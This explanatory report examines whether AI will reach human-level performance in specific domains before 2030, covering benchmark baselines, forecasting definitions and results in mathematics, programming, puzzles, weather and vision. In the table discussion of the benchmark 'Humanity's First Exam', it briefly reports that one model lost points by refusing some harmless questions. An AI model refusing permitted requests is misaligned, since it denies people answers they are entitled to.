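# Will AI reach human-level performance in specific domains before 2030? The evidence and the forecasting methods

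## What "human-level in a domain" means and what a forecast must specify

Forecasts of human-level AI in a domain estimate when AI systems will do a particular kind of mental work at least as well as people. A domain is any kind of work narrow enough to test on its own, such as proving theorems, writing software or predicting world events. Most such forecasts concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, and many start from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models with each other and with people. Many benchmarks consist of checkable tasks, which have answers that a computer can verify easily and automatically, such as formal proofs or programs that come with tests. Other tasks, such as judging a research proposal, need an expert to grade them. A benchmark becomes much less useful at saturation, when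 scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate one model from the next.

By late 2026, frontier models have passed most people in some domains. People can still agree on every score and disagree about whether AI is "human-level", because the phrase can mean different things. A forecast of when AI will reach that level must specify which people the AI has to match, how much time and money each side gets, how reliable the result must be, and whether the test is a benchmark or real work.

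### Four choices behind "human-level"

Whether an AI system counts as human-level can depend on which people it is compared with, as a competition at MIT showed. The competition used questions from FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 mathematics questions, some of them hard even for Fields Medal winners. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes how the group split about forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts into eight teams of four or five and gave each team 4.5 hours and internet access to answer 23 questions. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the best AI system on the benchmark, scored higher than the average team but lower than all eight teams combined.

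Time and money matter because both people and AI systems do better with more of them. A model that matches an accountant's work at a hundred times the accountant's fee is human-level in accuracy, but too expensive for firms to use. Reliability matters because a benchmark score is usually an average, and some jobs leave less room for failure than others. Dispensing medicine leaves less room than programming because a wrong dose can't be taken back, whereas a faulty program can easily be rerun.

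*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between the date when a capable system first exists, the date when people use it widely, and the date when it measurably changes productivity or employment. The gaps between these dates can be long. Productivity gains from electrifying American factories lagged adoption by two to four decades. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

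An invented example shows how much these choices can change a forecast date. Suppose a benchmark consists of 1,000 tax returns, each with one hidden error. The percentages below show the share of errors that each year's best AI model finds. The median tax professional finds 70% of the errors, and the best expert in the country finds 91%. A tax office, which has a second person review every return, requires 99%.

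| Year | Best AI score | Line crossed that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 61% | none |
| 2026 | 74% | median professional (70%) |
| 2027 | 86% | none |
| 2028 | 93% | best expert (91%) |
| 2029 | 97% | none |
| 2030 | 99% | required reliability (99%) |

Whether AI reached human level before 2030 depends on the standard. It matched the median professional in 2026 and the best expert in 2028, but it did not meet the tax office's standard, which no single person meets either. The last two points of score are harder to gain than they seem, because the model has to cut its errors from 30 per thousand returns to 10. Even in 2030, the benchmark leaves out much of the job, such as getting missing papers from a client.

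### How researchers measure people

A human baseline, against which AI is compared, is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Benchmark developers often treat it as an afterthought. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 101 reports that introduce benchmarks of questions about images. It found that 52 gave no human baseline, more than a quarter gave a human score without the number of people behind it, and only one stated a time limit.

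They then measured how much such details matter. Their 153 participants answered questions on 960 images from ten benchmarks. When participants saw an image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, they got 66.9% right. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81.0%, and on one benchmark the gap reached 24 points. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse and 6 beat the people who had time. Even the better condition is no ceiling on human ability. On V\*, a benchmark of small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%, while participants in the study managed 60.6% at best, possibly because nobody can make out such details on a fixed-size screen without zooming. (The comparison is rough, since the study used a sample of the questions and fewer answer options.)

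*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) adapts long-established methods from psychology for AI researchers. Under this framework, researchers recruit participants from the population that the claim is about and exclude members of their own team. They give people and the machine the same tasks, or tasks matched for difficulty. They run a small pilot to check that participants understand the instructions, and mix in a few very easy questions to identify those who are not paying attention. They publish the spread between people as well as the average. Some well-known claims look weak by this standard. Cowley and colleagues cite one report of better-than-human image classification that relied on a single human annotator.

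Recruitment is hardest when the baseline is supposed to represent experts. A doctorate in the wrong subfield doesn't help much, so *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the results of scientific experiments, gives each participant questions from their own speciality. Experts also have to make an effort to answer correctly. In pilot studies for *ChatBench* (2025), which tested ordinary online workers, paying for correct answers slightly raised average accuracy in 19 of 27 comparisons.

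Giving people and AI systems equal tools is a newer difficulty, because skilled people now do much of their work with AI. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a test of protein design, 11 verified specialists had one to four hours per task and could search the web, but had to block AI-generated search results. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill in choosing and interpreting experiments, gave people and models the same AI system to write their code, but the people had to do the scientific thinking themselves. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) let its two human participants use an AI coding assistant. The AI agent under test did worse than the stronger of the two on most tasks, but this doesn't show how it compares with a person working without AI.

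Two people are also a very small sample for a human baseline. Suppose professionals' scores on some test have a standard deviation of 15 points. The average of two randomly chosen professionals then has a standard error of about 11 points, and the average of eleven has a standard error of 4.5, so a model that scores a few points above either average may not exceed the profession's true average. If the baseline is instead the best human attempt, as it is for each task in *TasteVal*, it rises with the number of people recruited. The best of two randomly chosen people stands, on average, at the 67th percentile of their group, and the best of ten at the 91st. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, therefore requires developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources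 they had. If developers summarize human performance with a figure that is neither an average nor the measure they use for the model, they must also justify that choice.

Benchmark answer keys are sometimes unreliable. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on social and moral judgement, humour and similar matters. On average, participants agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On a benchmark about whether remarks are supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. A model that scores 90% on such a test mostly agrees with the people who wrote the key, but it has not clearly surpassed anyone. Ying and colleagues also distinguish human-level performance, which means equal accuracy, from human-like performance, which means similar patterns of error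 and doubt. Forecasts about domains almost always concern human-level performance.

Poor baselines can overstate or understate how well AI performs relative to people. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reviewed claims of "superhuman" language understanding and concluded that the evidence supported neither those claims nor the claim that people were better.

### The milestones forecasters use

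Some forecasts specify a benchmark score, and others specify a milestone. Several of the most discussed milestones come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. For software, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI that a leading AI company would keep using for coding even if it had to give up all its human software engineers to do so. For AI research, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a Superhuman AI Researcher as AI whose work alone a company would prefer to that of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) covers every domain and is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

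These phrases leave the four choices partly open, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) specifies them. The Automated Coder may use 5% of the company's computing power, and must on its own be as productive as the company's present-day human coders would be without AI. The Superhuman AI Researcher may use 1% for its research decisions, and must match a staff in which every researcher is as skilled as the best one. TED-AI must be able to fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. The definition of TED-AI still varies slightly between documents. Lifland and colleagues describe it as able to automate all white-collar work, which is more than 95% of remote jobs.

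The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) used a different definition in its surveys of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate predictions of world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system may cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The definition specifies whom the AI is compared with, how much it may cost and which work counts. It uses professionals' performance in 2025 so that the bar does not rise as they adopt AI. Because the system must meet the standard in every such occupation,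 a single one where it falls short would delay the AGI date, even though AI could outperform lawyers, programmers and analysts years earlier.

The older survey term, high-level machine intelligence, is less settled. Sarma and colleagues trace one version to a survey published in 2016, where it meant machines able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. A 2023 survey of AI researchers set a much higher bar, unaided machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and the median forecast was 2047. In the same survey, the median date for all human occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116. The two descriptions sound so similar that much of the 69-year gap must come from wording, so anyone who quotes such a date should include the question that produced it.

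### Median, mode and range

A forecast must define its target and express uncertainty about when AI will reach it. The most direct way to express that uncertainty is to give a probability by a date, such as a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. A full forecast gives such a probability for every date, and most published figures are summaries of it. The median is the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance of arrival, and the mode is the most likely year.

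The mode and the median can be years apart. A forecaster might give a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and 48% later or never. The mode is 2027, the most likely year, even though the forecaster sees an 82% chance that the milestone won't arrive that year. The median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) made the distinction between a modal year and a median a public issue. It told a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many readers took the year in the title as a firm prediction. In a note added that November, the authors explained that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median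 for AGI, in the sense of TED-AI, was 2028 when *AI 2027* was published, and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. The Guardian and other newspapers later compared the old mode with newer medians, and so overstated how far the forecasts had moved. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The authors are partly to blame, as they concede, because they had not displayed their medians prominently.

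A range shows how uncertain a forecast is, which neither the median nor the mode does alone. In December 2025 Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The first two dates are five years apart, and the last two are more than fifty. Forecasts of this kind usually have a long right tail, because an unforeseen obstacle can delay a technology by decades, but the technology cannot arrive earlier than the present. That tail makes the median later than the mode.

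Many forecasts also depend on a condition that headlines tend to omit. The median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if that happens, a median year of 2050. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and even odds only some time between 2050 and 2065. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. When Lifland and colleagues wrote in November that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a later arrival will not prove that forecast wrong if governments or companies slow development.

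## Mathematics, programming, puzzles and weather: domains where answers can be checked

AI has made some of its clearest gains relative to human performance in domains where answers are easy to check. By December 2026 it had helped settle mathematical questions that were more than a century old, and one model was predicting hurricane paths better than the official forecasters. In each of these domains, though, AI has passed some human baselines but not others.

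### Why checkable tasks advance faster

Developers first train a language model to predict text, so the model learns to imitate the people who wrote it. To improve the model beyond imitation, they need a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Paying experts to grade millions of attempts would cost too much, but a computer can grade them when the task is checkable. Researchers call this technique reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The leading companies keep their current recipes secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published an influential one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Leaving out some details that keep the training stable, it works like this:

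1. The model receives a problem and writes a group of attempts, say 16. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. A program checks each attempt. For a mathematics problem it compares the final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem it runs tests. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
3. The training algorithm compares each attempt with the group. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.
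4. The algorithm adjusts the model to make the words in the positive attempts more likely and the words in the negative attempts less likely.
5. The cycle starts again with new problems.

The model can learn without being shown a correct solution, but it has to find one itself occasionally. If all 16 attempts fail, none is better than the rest and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore look for problems that the model solves some of the time, and they can move to harder ones as it improves. Mathematics and programming suit this method because both have a huge supply of problems at every level of difficulty.

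Easy checking also helps after training, because a model can attempt one problem many times, or thousands of different problems, and its developers can discard the failures. A proof checker can go through a thousand wrong proofs to find a correct one, which no mathematician would do.

The same check gives researchers a clean measurement, since a proof checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. Easier measurement may exaggerate how far ahead the checkable domains are, because equally fast improvement at something nobody can score would be harder to notice.

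Checks can miss errors. A model can reach the right number through wrong reasoning, and a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests. Easy checking doesn't guarantee fast progress either. In March 2026, frontier models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles that a computer grades.

### Mathematics

In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for some of the world's best high-school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes that summer as a tipping point, but points out that Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers. Research mathematicians work on problems that nobody has solved yet.

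For an open problem, the human baseline is the work of everyone who has tried to solve it. This is a demanding standard, because those people had no time limit and could build on one another's work for generations. AI met it in May 2026, when an OpenAI language model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). In July an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939. The result came out on a Sunday afternoon, and mathematicians had verified it by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026).

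In August OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had found new results on ten open mathematics problems. The company put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each.

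*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes 722 papers on 372 open problems that OpenAI published in a single day in October. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. It reported full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems the model tried. It reported solutions to special cases for another 27% of the 372. For 42% of the 372, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. An average result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. A 6% success rate on open problems is extraordinary at that price, since no person could attempt 4,000 of them.

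The most famous result followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the "nontrivial" zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. If they do, the best estimate of how many primes lie below a number *x* is off by at most about the square root of *x*. One of OpenAI's October papers had already proved a weaker limit of about *x*^(7/8). Ignoring smaller factors, for *x* = 10^16 the October limit is around 10^14, while the limit from the Riemann hypothesis is around 10^8.

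Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about such a proof, which Torres (2026) lists in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Reviewers need to know if the theorem as written in Lean means the same as the one mathematicians have in mind, if Lean accepts the code without errors, if the code's conclusion really is that theorem, and if the proof works only because of a flaw in Lean.

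Reviewers worked through all four within a day. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), they used separately written tools to compare the proof's conclusion with the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. An independent rebuild of the code reproduced the exported proof byte for byte. Several checking programs then accepted it, and the main results use only Lean's standard axioms. Ordinary proofs take much longer to check. On the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Readers reported problems in it within hours, but they used AI models to find them.

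Two results in theoretical computer science followed within four days. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) describes one of them, VP ≠ VNP, as a problem that computer scientists had treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, the still-open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. VP ≠ VNP concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. A well-known shortcut makes the determinant of a large table quick to calculate, but nobody had found one for the permanent. Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that no comparable shortcut exists, because the number of additions and multiplications needed must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

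The other result settled how fast two large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers, or matrices, can be multiplied. The school method takes about *n*³ operations, and decades of work had brought the exponent down to about 2.37. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. An AI-generated proof from OpenAI showed that it is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). For *n* = 10,000, that would reduce the school method's roughly one trillion operations to about a billion, ignoring constant factors, which can make such methods useless in practice.

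Famous examples could give a distorted picture, because people hear about the successes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) therefore ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and took the top 100. Of these, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the record for a single year was four. The analysis also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving that something always holds. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's October release.

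The ranking is imperfect because papers mention a problem often when many other results depend on it, and such a problem need not be the hardest or most important. The jump is still far too large for the choice of ranking to explain, since even in the best earlier year mathematicians resolved only an eighth as many. Less famous problems are harder to count. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website devoted to the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of them years earlier. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concludes that mathematical discovery has probably sped up but is hard to benchmark. Submissions of new papers have doubled in some areas in under a year, but the number of submissions doesn't measure the papers' value.

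These results differ in how much human help the AI had. Torres cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who notes that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge guided Claude for months. By Alpöge's account, he steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Riemann proof is therefore evidence that an expert with AI can outdo all experts working without it, while the October release is better evidence about what AI can do with little human help.

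Many mathematicians object that solving problems is the wrong thing to measure. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the most prestigious prizes in mathematics, published a declaration against AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark (full text in Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems, but call solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then studied, simplified and eventually taught to students. AI could produce a large number of true-or-false answers without that insight or the study and teaching that followed it.

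Early reactions to the October papers support part of this argument. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had understood almost none of the proofs. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can find approximate answers to hard optimization problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for many years but could not read the paper without AI help. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies to the medallists that human mathematics already includes arguments too long for any one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups. He adds that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret AI proofs too.

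Neither side disputes that AI has passed mathematicians' record at resolving well-known problems. Nobody has shown that it matches good mathematicians at explaining a proof or choosing worthwhile questions. Both abilities are hard to score automatically, so the training method that worked for proofs is hard to apply to them.

### Programming

Programming contests allow a direct comparison between people and AI systems, because both can attempt the same new problems within the same time limit. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, teams of three students had five hours to solve twelve problems. The best team solved eleven. OpenAI reported that its system solved all twelve in the same time, and Google DeepMind reported that its system solved ten, which would have earned second place. The AI systems had more computing resources, since they ran in data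 centres while each student team shared one computer.

Two months earlier, in July 2025, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak had beaten OpenAI's system, which came second, in a different kind of contest, the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals. Contestants there spend ten hours on one optimization problem with no known best solution, and their programs are ranked by the quality of their solutions. Both contests took place more than a year ago, and models have improved a lot since, so Dębiak's win is weak evidence about what people can still do better in December 2026.

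In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that AI reached 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming contest problems, by the end of 2025. Todd had expected 23% by the end of 2026, and even that was well above the average forecast of experts and superforecasters. But the score is weak evidence of whether AI has passed people unless we know how human contestants do on the same problems.

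A contest problem also states everything the programmer needs to know, and the solution is a short program that nobody has to maintain. Software engineers, by contrast, often have to find out what a customer wants and change code that other people depend on. Tests can check some of this work, but rarely all of it.

Finding security flaws is closer to real work, and the results are still fairly easy to check because an engineer can often confirm a flaw by reproducing it. *How much has discovery accelerated?* examined how many flaws software projects disclosed. For cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used open-source packages, most of the additional disclosures in 2026 credited AI. For Microsoft, the Firefox browser and databases that cover many products, only a small share did. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly than the number of known flaws, so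 many of the new finds may matter less.

AI has therefore outperformed the best student teams at short, well-defined problems. The disclosure figures show that it does useful work on real software, but they include no human baseline because nobody gave human specialists the same code and amount of time.

### Puzzles

The ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles that are fairly easy for people but have been hard for AI. The earlier ones show a few examples of coloured grids that change according to an unstated rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games without instructions. A player has to try out the controls, work out the goal, and then reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so a model can win every game and still score below 100% if it uses too many actions.

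When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026 with its paper *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later, the gap had mostly closed. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which ARC Prize verified, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and gives the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

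| Date | Model | Test setup | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | frontier models at launch | standard | under 1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | standard | 70.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | standard | 79% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |

The test setup is the software that connects a model to the games, and it can determine, for example, what the model remembers from earlier moves. Astra gained almost 30 points from the adapted setup, more than the difference between the two companies' models on the standard one. Only scores on the standard setup allow a fair comparison between models. For comparing models with people, there is an argument for each setup. People play through a screen that suits human eyes and hands, so it may be fair to give the model a setup that suits it. But people don't need an engineer to prepare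 them for an unfamiliar game, and the benchmark was supposed to test the ability to cope with unfamiliar games.

AI has thus matched the human baseline on the adapted setup but not on the standard one. A forecast that AI would reach human level on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026 could be right or wrong depending on the setup, which few forecasters would have thought to specify. The baseline also needs care, because people can solve every game but a typical person may not solve them all.

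The previous version, ARC-AGI-2, stayed difficult for AI longer. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues' paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. Low scores on a new puzzle benchmark have therefore been a poor guide to how long it will stay difficult.

### Weather

Weather forecasting has a long record of professionals doing their real job, which most AI benchmarks lack. When a storm threatens, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center normally publish a new forecast every six hours, with the storm's expected position and wind speed up to five days ahead. Anyone can later check these forecasts against what the storm did. The standard measure for a storm's path is track error, the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's centre.

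The weather also supplies the training signal, more simply than in mathematics. The historical record already contains the right answers, so a weather model doesn't need to make attempts and collect rewards. Google DeepMind trained its hurricane model to predict what happened next, using reconstructions of past global weather and records of nearly 5,000 cyclones.

*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, 2026) compares this model with the center's official forecasts. In the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model predicted storms' paths more accurately, with errors up to 30% smaller five days ahead. It predicted storms' strength about as well as the official forecasts did.

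The center's staff, who make the official forecasts, have used AI models since June 2025 and rank DeepMind's among their best tools, according to the news agency AFP in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). So Lowry was in effect comparing DeepMind's model with forecasters who could consult it and many others. Those forecasters can still do worse than the model alone, because they can't know in advance which model will do best on a given storm. They weigh several, and the weaker ones can pull the official forecast away from the strongest.

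The comparison also covers only part of one season. Atlantic hurricane activity usually peaks around 10 September, so many of the year's storms were still to come, and few storms last long enough to test many five-day forecasts. AFP reports stronger evidence that the model is better than older software. On average, its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which gives people in a storm's path about one more day to prepare.

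AI now predicts the paths of storms better than professionals with modern tools, at least for the first part of the 2026 season. It has matched them in predicting storm strength. Track error doesn't measure the rest of a hurricane forecaster's job, which includes deciding when to issue a warning and explaining the danger to local officials.

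## Perception, judgement and professional work: domains where the comparison is mixed

In some domains, AI can appear better than people or far worse, depending on what researchers count as success. The best models answer simple everyday questions more accurately than the people who took the same test, but there are a few questions they get wrong almost every time. They predict world events about as well as the best human forecasters, yet they do little better than guessing when they judge research proposals. In tests of freelance work, even the best model failed to meet a paying client's standard on most projects.

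### Everyday questions and vision

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a group of coffee mugs, and the model has to count those without steam. The team collected AI blunders that had spread on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if at least one model on a test panel got it wrong at least once. This selection concentrates the benchmark on models' weak spots, so its scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

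The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change the names, the order or the layout but need the same skill. Each of 18 models answered every question six times without tools. Kelly and colleagues calculated the usual one-try accuracy and a much stricter measure, the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each question in a family four times.

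One wrong answer can greatly lower a model's score on the stricter measure. Suppose a model answers three of the four questions in a family correctly all six times, and the fourth correctly five times out of six. Its one-try accuracy is 23 out of 24, or about 96%. But four answers picked at random from its six to the fourth question have a one in three chance of all being right, so the model scores 33% for consistency on that family.

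| Model | Right on one try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try and averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. The third column of the table shows a model's ceiling, what it can do at least once, and the last column shows its floor, what it does dependably. Models with almost the same ceiling can have very different floors. Claude Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try but 29 points behind on consistency. (Part of that gap comes from Opus refusing to answer some harmless questions.)

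The floor also depends on whether errors are random. If Astra's errors were random, its one-try accuracy would give it all 16 correct answers only about 70% of the time. The actual figure was 92.4% because its errors are concentrated on a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. Asking again doesn't fix these errors, whereas a second attempt often fixes random ones. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it got wrong only sometimes.

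Most of the remaining weakness is in vision. An AI judge attributed 73% of wrong answers to misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. A second AI judge assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. More time to reason helps much less with images than with text. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency fell by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but only 3 on vision.

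People showed the opposite pattern, scoring highest on vision questions and lowest on mathematical and algorithmic ones, such as listing every capital letter in a sentence. Across the benchmark's finer categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64, so categories that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. Someone who predicts a model's failures from what people find difficult will therefore often be wrong.

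People did less well on the benchmark than its premise suggests. Four people answered each original question once, without a calculator or other tools, and got 90.8% right. The twelve best models all scored higher on one try, even though the selection of questions favoured people. Kelly and colleagues discarded every question that fewer than three of the four people had solved, and kept only questions that a model had got wrong. Before any questions were discarded, people got 80.3% right.

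Nobody measured whether people are consistent. A person with 90.8% accuracy who made errors at random would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. This estimate is unrealistic because people differ from one another and would remember a question they had just answered. So *Humanity's First Exam* shows that models are less reliable than their one-try scores suggest, but not that they are less reliable than people.

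### Judging research proposals

Experts can disagree about whether a research idea is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can recognize the better of two proposals for AI safety research, comparing each model's choices with those of experts on 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing.

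With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the best model was probably better than chance and clearly worse than people. Luck probably raised its score somewhat, because it was the highest of several.

Newer models did no better. In November, Wang reran the test with three of them (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026). Two scored near chance and Astra scored below it, even though Astra had nearly solved the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and come first on *Humanity's First Exam*.

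The rerun is a counterexample to the assumption that all of AI's abilities rise together. If they did, progress in mathematics would be good evidence of progress elsewhere, and a model that is much better at proofs and puzzles should also be at least somewhat better at choosing between proposals. But the rerun is too small to establish that research judgement has stalled or declined, because a difference of a few points between two models could easily be chance.

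The answer key is also a weakness, because it records which proposals experts preferred, and nobody carried out all of them to see which produced useful results. A model that disagrees with the experts could occasionally be right. But this is a poor explanation for scores near 50%, since even a model with better judgement than the experts should agree with them on the obvious cases.

One plausible cause is that research judgement is hard to train because programs can't easily grade it. "Research judgement" may also cover several abilities that improve at different speeds. *TASTE* tests only choosing between written proposals, *TasteVal* concerns choosing and interpreting experiments, and *rTaste* (2026) concerns judgement early in a project.

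### Predicting world events

Predicting world events also takes judgement, but here reality eventually supplies the answer. The fastest way to test a forecaster would be to use questions that have already resolved. Such tests tend to flatter AI systems for several reasons:

- A model may have read about the outcome during training.
- If the model can search the web, it may find pages that someone wrote or updated after the event.
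- The choice of questions can give the answer away. Suppose that in December 2026 a researcher collects resolved questions, and one of them is whether a certain president will leave office before 2030. The question can only have resolved already if the president left, so the answer must be yes.
- Developers can adjust a system until it does well on the old questions, without making it any better at new ones.

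The best-known tests therefore use questions about the future, so researchers have to wait for the results. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

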